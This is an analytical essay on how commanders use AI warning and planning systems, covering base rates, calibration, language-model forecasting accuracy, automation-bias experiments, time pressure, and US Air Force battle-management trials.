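Software often does worse when conditions differ from its training data. Probasco and colleagues note that a system trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not work well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also point out that some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who has watched a fair coin land thousands of times still cannot predict the next toss, and an enemy's next move may be similarly unpredictable.

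The table shows the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile, first for the system as tested and then for the same system in worse conditions. In the worse conditions, it flags 80% of hostile aircraft and 5% of harmless ones.

| Base rate | As tested (99% and 1%) | In worse conditions (80% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 46% |

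A commander who knows only that the base rate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, and does not know whether the system is working as tested, can therefore place the chance of a threat anywhere from 1.6% to 84%. Bayes' rule helps the commander see which missing fact matters most and shows that a single precise figure would be misleading, but it cannot narrow the range without better inputs.

### What a confidence score means

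Even a well-calibrated confidence score is reliable only for cases like those on which the developers tested the system, and a change in the base rate can make it badly wrong. Suppose developers tested a classifier on images of which half showed hostile aircraft, and nine in ten of the images that scored 90% did show one. Because the images were evenly split, a 90% score has a likelihood ratio of 9. If only 1 aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, an aircraft that scores 90% has a 0.9% chance of being hostile. If 1 in 20 is hostile, the chance is 32%. Developers can correct for this if they know the new base rate.

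Calibration is also different from the ability to tell threats from harmless objects. If 1 in 1,000 tracks were hostile, a program that gave every track a 0.1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a commander, because it would rate hostile and harmless tracks the same.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Language models can produce a probability for almost any question, including whether a neighbouring country will attack. The public evidence on these probabilities comes mainly from forecasting questions, which are more like intelligence work than like identifying a radar track.

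Models forecast poorly when they answer alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions and found all of them overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 12 to 40 percentage points, and the worst result came from a model that reasoned at length before answering. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 questions and graded the answers by Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the later questions, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, while always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The models had no access to news, and newer ones have since replaced them.

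Systems that can search for information do much better. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system breaks a question into parts, retrieves recent reports and combines several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

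An AI system that forecasts well in one field may be poorly calibrated in another. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open problems in mathematics. The model put its chance of resolving each problem at 62% on average, but it resolved only 10% of them. A commander therefore needs the system's track record on the kind of question it is answering, which may not exist for enemy intentions in wartime.

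The officials who read these estimates are overconfident too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO members and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. These were quick survey answers rather than careful assessments, but a watch officer often has to answer quickly too.

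Friedman also found that officials were biased towards believing the claim they were asked to judge. Some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the two averages added up to 110% instead of 100%. A display that shows the question "Is this aircraft hostile?" could produce the same bias, and listing "strike aircraft", "airliner" and "unknown" side by side might reduce it.

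### "Likely" or 70%?

Written assessments often express probability in words instead of numbers. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Friedman et al. (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, cite a similar case from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. A general involved still regretted 16 years later not insisting on figures, because people had misread the Joint Chiefs' word "fair".

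*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, requires American intelligence analysts who express likelihood to choose from seven bands. "Likely", for example, covers 55–80%, and "almost certain" covers 95–99%. The standard also separates likelihood from confidence in the evidence, and bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst may think an attack 70% likely on the basis of one doubtful informant or ten good sources, a difference that a single score on a screen usually doesn't show.

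The scale does not suit rare threats. Its lowest band, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%, so it has no term for 1 in 1,000. If a flag raises the chance of a threat from 1 in 1,000 to 9%, the wording changes only from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", and a commander could easily miss the ninetyfold increase. Analysts may also not use the scale. One who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them followed it.

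*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the objection that numerical probabilities make guesses look scientific and so encourage risky action. The study had 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given either in words or in percentages. In the main group of 208, percentages made no clear difference to overall support for action. In a second group of 199, which saw only the hostage case, percentages lowered support for action from 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1.

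Numbers worked less well when officials made their own estimates. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers than those who used words, and their Brier scores were 14% worse. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the difference. Officials were also overconfident when they used words. In Friedman's later study, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

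Language models can also change the meaning of probability words when they convert them to numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked them in the same order as people do but generally gave higher figures. "Possible" averaged about 51%, against 37% for people. If an analyst writes that an attack is "possible" and a model turns this into a percentage for a summary, the threat may seem more likely even though there is no new evidence. The evidence favours giving commanders numbers, along with the reasons for uncertainty, and keeping the analyst's original wording available.

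### What false alerts do to people

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the system in the example produces about ten false flags for every real one. People who hear many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. It is sensible to respond less strongly to a 9% chance of a threat than to an 84% chance. But in a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. A crew that answered a random 9% of its flags and ignored the rest would miss 91% of the threats the system had found.

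In a 2007 study, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor with the help of an automated aid. They distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is getting on with other work while the aid is silent. When the aid often missed problems, mainly reliance fell. When it often gave false alarms, both fell, and overall performance suffered more. A crew whose system often gives false alarms may therefore respond less to its alerts and also stop trusting its silence. They would then go back to checking every track, which uses up the attention the system was meant to save.

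The cry-wolf effect is not inevitable. Wickens and other colleagues later examined 495 collision alerts from American air traffic control, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded more slowly. They could see the aircraft for themselves and often acted before the alert. A commander who sees only the finished assessment has less protection against the effect because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

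Rare threats are also easy to miss on a screen. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected that many of the misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no", and most disappeared when people could correct their answers. Later experiments with simulated luggage still found many misses even when people could do this.

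Software can help by screening the images first, because threats are far more common among flagged images than in the whole set. But threats are even rarer among the unflagged images. In the example, a person checking those for the software's mistakes would be looking for one hostile aircraft in 99,000, and threats that rare are very hard to notice.

### Where to set the alert

Bayes' rule tells a commander how likely a threat is, and the decision to act also depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the aircraft is hostile, M the cost of missing an attack and A the cost of acting on a false alarm. If acting would prevent the attack, the expected cost of waiting is p × M and that of acting is (1 − p) × A. Acting is better when

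p/(1 − p) > A/M.

At a 9% chance of a threat, acting on the warning is justified only if missing an attack would be more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The same warning could easily justify sending up two fighters to look, since a false alarm would waste little more than fuel. It might not justify firing a missile, because the aircraft could be an airliner with 300 people on board. Weighing the lives at risk on each side is a moral and political judgement that no classifier can settle.

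The software also needs a threshold, a score above which it raises a flag. Some harmless aircraft look more dangerous than some hostile ones, so their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more threats but produces more false alarms. The table assumes that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. It covers a million tracks, of which 1,000 are hostile.

| Threshold | Threats missed | False flags | Chance that a flag is real |
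|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | About 59,000 | 1.7% |
| Middle, as in the example | 10 | About 10,000 | 9% |
| High | About 59 | About 1,000 | 49% |

A reviewer who makes 50 checks an hour would need about 1,200 hours to check all the flags at the low threshold, 220 at the middle one and 39 at the high one. The low threshold flags the most threats, but a tired or sceptical reviewer could miss more than nine of them, and fewer threats would then be caught than at the middle threshold.

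In a crisis, the higher base rate of hostile aircraft is a reason to lower the threshold, but a false alarm also does more harm when shooting down a harmless aircraft could start a war, which is a reason to raise it. The only way to reduce both missed threats and false alarms is to distinguish hostile from harmless aircraft more accurately, using a sharper sensor or an independent source such as a fighter pilot's look at the aircraft. The commander may have to wait for that information while the aircraft comes closer.

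## When do people accept a wrong assessment or reject a right one?

Even a good warning system is sometimes wrong, so a commander has to know when to follow it. Psychologists study how well people do this by giving them a task and advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong. They then count the commission errors, the omission errors and the times people reject correct advice.

How often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice depends partly on how willing they are to follow the machine. Greater willingness, like a lower alert threshold, leads them to accept more wrong advice but reject less right advice. To reduce both errors, they have to become better at telling when the machine is wrong.

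### A computer that contradicted the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

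Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid gave correct instructions for 88, gave wrong instructions for six and failed to announce the other six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

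In *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, Skitka writes that the students on average thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both types. A low opinion of an aid may therefore do little to prevent errors by an officer who has stopped checking it.

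The aid still improved the students' overall results. Students with the aid responded properly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for students working alone. On the 88 events where the aid's instructions were correct, they responded properly to 83, against 72 for students working alone, and this gain outweighed the harm from the other 12. But they also made errors that students working alone almost never made, and a few such errors could matter more to a missile crew than a better average.

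In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would reduce errors. Half of the crews had one member and half had two, both responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, which took some of their attention, but people often make less effort when they share a task. Several reviewers in an operations room could also make less effort if each assumes that someone else has checked the track.

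Some people make commission errors because they never check the other evidence. Others see it but give it too little weight. Still others look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, and may sincerely report afterwards that they checked.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with a military task and a much larger group. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures, each shown for 10 or 7 seconds with some identifying features hidden.

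In most rounds, respondents then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate depended on a respondent's "AI background", an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for people with more, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn link this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it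 about as much as they should.

However, the curve shows how often people switched, not how often switching was a mistake. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people accepted less wrong advice or rejected more right advice. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 people fully answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

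Respondents' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Respondents switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI to the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an untrained human to make more mistakes than an unfinished program.

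### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They reasoned that future officers might rely on AI too much because modern warfare rewards speed, or might use it more carefully because they study military technology and high-stakes decisions.

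The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where respondents could catch a wrong recommendation by checking the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

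The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right and a commission error was impossible. Since roughly half of the advice was wrong, the chance of following a wrong recommendation was about twice these figures. The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

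Even the adjusted rates include trials in which the AI could not have misled the respondent. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, it agreed with any respondent who had already chosen the wrong answer. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If they were about as accurate in the timed rounds, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35%.

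This makes the cadets look better, but they may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could recognise the aircraft, not because they understood AI better. With two choices, 52% is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is only a rough measure of recognition skill.

The figure of about 45% for rejecting right advice, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets judged five easier pictures each, or 1,180, and received AI advice in about 44% of trials. That gives about 519 trials with advice, very close to the 516 in the paper. The civilian total matches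 in the same way.

If so, the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and the 229 "rejections" would be nearly nine in ten of those. Many of these cadets had probably identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. It also concludes that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The counts don't establish that, nor do they show that soldiers reject nearly half of the good advice they receive.

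The groups differed more clearly in how they used information about the adviser. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For civilians, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. In the experiment, the description of the adviser's testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but in a real headquarters a system's test record is one of the best reasons to trust or doubt it.

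It is unclear why the cadets differed from the civilians. West Point selects its students as well as training them, and the cadets who took part volunteered from a group of 529. They all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The surveys were done in 2022 and 2025, and public experience of AI grew quickly in between. Cadets scored much higher on AI background, but in the statistical model this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so the study gives little direct support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected them.

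Applying the result to commanders requires more caution. The cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. They looked at one picture at a time with nothing else to do, so the experiment did not test information overload. It also could not measure omission errors, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to change their answer. Its advice was also much worse than that of any system a force would want to use. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors from automation bias when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cadets who had worked with an excellent classifier for a year might therefore check it less.

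Standing orders could also matter more than individual psychology. If a headquarters tells its staff to accept every label above a certain score, they will act on wrong labels however sceptical they are.

A French experiment came closer to a real workload. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, had 40 military aircrew fly low over terrain for 15 minutes in a virtual cockpit. Every 90 seconds, a simulated drone proposed a target with a short statement about its position, and the crew member had up to 10 seconds to decide whether the statement matched a picture. Half of the statements were wrong. Before any special training, participants misjudged about half of all the statements, which is no better than chance. The study does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections,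 and the judgement itself was difficult. It does show that requiring a person's approval may add almost no protection when that person is busy with another task.

### What people say about trust

Some surveys suggest that military officers are cautious about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite two studies by Paul Lushenko, one written with Robert Sparrow, and report that the military groups they covered trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The study with Sparrow covered cadets' attitudes to future war. The other was a conjoint experiment in the US military, a type of survey in which people judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies at random. This method can show which features make officers say they would trust a system.

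People may respond to an alarm differently from how they say they should. Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers reminded airline pilots that a real engine fire would trigger five other indicators besides the warning message. During the flight, the system displayed a false fire message. Aviation Today reports that nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

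The pilots probably meant what they said in the questionnaire. People answering a questionnaire have time to think of a general rule, whereas an alarm interrupts them and suggests an immediate action. People may also not realize how little they check. Horowitz and Kahn did find that people who trusted AI more were more likely to change their answers on its advice, but in the West Point study, attitudes to AI did not predict which respondents would follow wrong advice. A force that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on a system has to observe them using it, including when it is wrong.

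### Does haste make it worse?

In most experiments, people rely on a machine more when they are in a hurry, as might be expected, since following advice is usually quicker than checking it. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Those with less time to evaluate the aid's recommendations depended on it more.

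*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a similar result for photographs of faces. The 129 participants judged whether two photographs, displayed for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, showed the same person. They gave a first answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial-recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials when they had 2 seconds to look and 14.8% when they had 10. Part of the increase occurred because hurried first answers were less accurate and so conflicted with the system more often.

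People who use a tool more often are not always deferring to it. They may be delegating more of the arithmetic while still making the important choices themselves. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants planned strikes by matching missiles to missions, and could call on software to help. They used the software more when time ran short, but the study found no statistically significant change in how they approached the problem.

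Greater reliance also does not always mean that people accept more errors. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathology professionals, whose expertise makes them more comparable to trained analysts than students are. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that certain genetic tests require.

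In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), participants changed a right answer to a wrong one when given wrong advice. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the countdown seemed to make the errors larger. These estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all images, participants also moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time.

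The AI reduced the average error of the estimates, but at the threshold it accompanied 38 new mistakes and only 29 corrections. Average error can therefore fall while the decisions that depend on the estimates get slightly worse. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since the same person may give a different estimate two weeks later, and there was no second reading without AI for comparison.

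Hua and colleagues also found no statistically clear increase in accepted errors when people had less time. When the facial-recognition system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of right answers by 44% after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. This fits the expectation that people accept more errors when rushed, but each person saw only two wrong decisions at each viewing time, too few to settle the question. Such errors are hard to study because a system as reliable as a good real one makes too few of them to examine closely, while people have less reason to trust one that is often wrong.

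By contrast, people used advice less accurately under time pressure in Tatasciore and Loft (2024), *Can Increased Automation Transparency Mitigate the Effects of Time Pressure on Automation Use?*. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting automated suggestions. They were less accurate when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, and reported a heavier workload.

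Whether time pressure helps or harms depends largely on how reliable the aid is. In the drone search, greater dependence on the aid improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was not. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explain that people with plenty of time tend to ignore a very reliable aid and do worse than it would alone. Time pressure can stop them from overruling it. The benefit was greater for targets that were hard to find, where people's own judgement was presumably less accurate.

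Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey studied time pressure in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, the shorter time limit reduced performance with or without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only among participants who worked alone.

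The order may matter because people who inspect the image first have their own evidence before they get advice. People who see the advice first may search less thoroughly, especially when they are in a hurry. In another luggage experiment, people under greater time pressure uncovered less of the image when it contained no threat. The surveys of cadets and civilians all asked for a first answer before giving advice, which may have made wrong advice easier to resist. In the Maven system, by contrast, a yellow box already marks the possible target when the analyst looks at the image.

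Laboratory countdowns may also poorly represent military time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a time limit on each one. People with a backlog can spend more time on a hard case by hurrying the easy ones, although they may hurry cases that need more time. A commander facing a missile has a real countdown, while an analyst reviewing a long target list has a backlog more like the pathologist's.

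Only one of these studies of time pressure used military participants making simulated decisions to attack. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy acted as drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly unjustified, and 60% where they had to weigh a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The study reports no effect of time pressure or AI on these choices.

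In the same study, participants rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and it was slightly lower when they had 4 seconds than when they had 15. Both differences are small, and the analysis doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so it cannot show whether participants relied on the AI too much. The decline still deserves attention because the students in the simulator who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors.

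### Why a person with a machine can do worse than the machine

People often do better with a machine's advice than without it, but still worse than the machine alone. In the face-matching experiment, participants were right 65% of the time before they saw the system's decision and 79% afterwards, but the system alone was right 92% of the time. Rieger and Manzey found the same pattern in most of their comparisons. In the flight simulator, students with the aid did only about as well as the aid alone, with about 89 correct responses compared with 88.

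A little algebra shows how hard it is for a reviewer to improve on a good machine. Let a be the machine's accuracy. Let c be the share of the machine's errors on which the person's final answer is right, and w the share of its right answers on which the person's final answer is wrong. The accuracy of the two together is

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c.

This is higher than a only if the errors the person corrects outnumber the right answers the person spoils, which means that

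c/w > a/(1 − a).

A machine that is right 92.3% of the time gives about 12 right answers for every wrong one, so a reviewer must be at least 12 times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one to avoid lowering overall accuracy. Hua and colleagues' figures imply that participants ended up with the right answer on about 27% of the system's errors and the wrong answer on about 17% of its correct decisions, a ratio of only 1.6. If the machine were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be at least 99. Improving the machine makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything, unless the reviewer improves too.

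The same figures show that participants lost accuracy by keeping their own answers too often. When a participant's first answer differed from the system's, the system was right about 90% of the time, so the best simple policy would have been to always switch to its answer. Participants switched in only about 49% of the disagreements where the system was right and 40% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

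Participants relied mostly on their own confidence when deciding whether to follow the system. Those who had guessed at first often changed their answer, and those who felt certain seldom did, whether the system was right or wrong. But answers that participants called "definite" were right only 74% of the time, compared with 92% for the system, a figure the instructions had stated. Algorithm aversion in this experiment may therefore have had less to do with dislike of machines than with participants' overconfidence in their own judgment of the pictures. The same person could show automation bias on a picture that seemed difficult and algorithm aversion on one that seemed easy.

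The participants had no professional training in face matching, and they could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's decision, so they had to decide whether to accept it without checking. An air-defence officer who can get independent evidence has a better chance of finding the machine's errors without rejecting many of its correct outputs.

Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a reviewer cancels ten correct "hostile" labels on distant aircraft that the force can check again a minute later, and also stops one missile from hitting an airliner. This reviewer makes the combined system less accurate, but most commanders would still want that person reviewing the labels. The case for human review is weakest when the reviewer sees only the data the machine used, has only a few seconds to look, and has less information about the object than the machine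 does.

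## Does AI ease the commander's load or move it elsewhere?

Military headquarters had too much sensor data before they had AI. Staffs already have trouble sorting the information they need to run a war, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, and nobody looks at most of what the sensors collect. The case for AI therefore rests on comparing it with an overloaded staff rather than a perfect one. If analysts have time to watch only one of every twenty hours of drone footage, software that scans all of it but misses a fifth of the vehicles will still find many more than they would.

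Machines are well suited to filtering, merging and summarising reports. A program can apply the same test to the ten-thousandth report as to the first, and can keep every earlier report available while it processes the next. If it takes over this work, officers have more time for decisions that need military or moral judgement. Officers also make many mistakes, so a tool can improve on their work without being flawless. A fair test of this argument would measure both the quality of decisions and how much work is left for people.

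### Crews with and without AI

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI with battle-management crews, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Most rounds are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week round, company and Air Force programmers build tools, and crews try them in simulated combat. A round called MASH linked the tools from the first three rounds.

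| Round | What the software did | Speed and quantity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Proposed possible actions, such as a strike or a rescue | Average decision time fell to a seventh; three times as many valid options | About as many as people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons with targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Officially about as many as people made, but some plans would not have worked |
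| DASH-3, September 2025 | Built fuller plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Carried out all three steps in sequence | One participant's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Processed data for a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | Faster, but no figures | No figures |

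*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, in which American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second, practice may explain some of the sevenfold improvement, but probably not all of it. The Air Force also cited what it called anecdotal evidence that the tools helped crews process information and made them more confident.

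The plans and times reported for the second round in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) imply that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the increase at sixteenfold in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop. The two figures presumably measure different stages of the work.

Accounts of the errors differ too. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also says that in one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, but that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the plans were not viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the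 right sensor in particular weather.

The third round produced the most impressive result. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of those made by people. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. The crews had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

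In war, staff also face unfamiliar problems and documents they have had no time to learn, so a program's perfect recall is an advantage. But the company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its program could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing plans was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the process. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake the general described.

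The Air Force ran these experiments, measured the results and announced them. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, a research unit, collected workload data in the second round, but the department's account includes no scores. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying after the July 2026 round that a well-designed team of people and machines can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". Again the announcement gives no figures, although a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows specialists analysing workload data during the event. The workload scores would be the most direct evidence on whether the tools reduce the load.

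A participant's remark about MASH suggests that AI tools may not ease the commander's load. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports Captain Adam Sochia as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it could do five or six. This is one officer's impression, and a week's practice may have helped. The organisers were also still analysing their data when they spoke to the press, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). But if Sochia is right, his team spent the time it saved on more tasks and was as busy as before.

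### Language models on the staff

Evidence from headquarters staffs consists mostly of impressions. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan's first plan did not account for resource limits, but it looked sound and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan would not work. Even then, one player defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

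Here the team saved time at the start but lost it later to rework, when it had less time to spare. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. People also become attached to plans from colleagues, and the game did not test whether a flawed human plan would have held the team back for as long.

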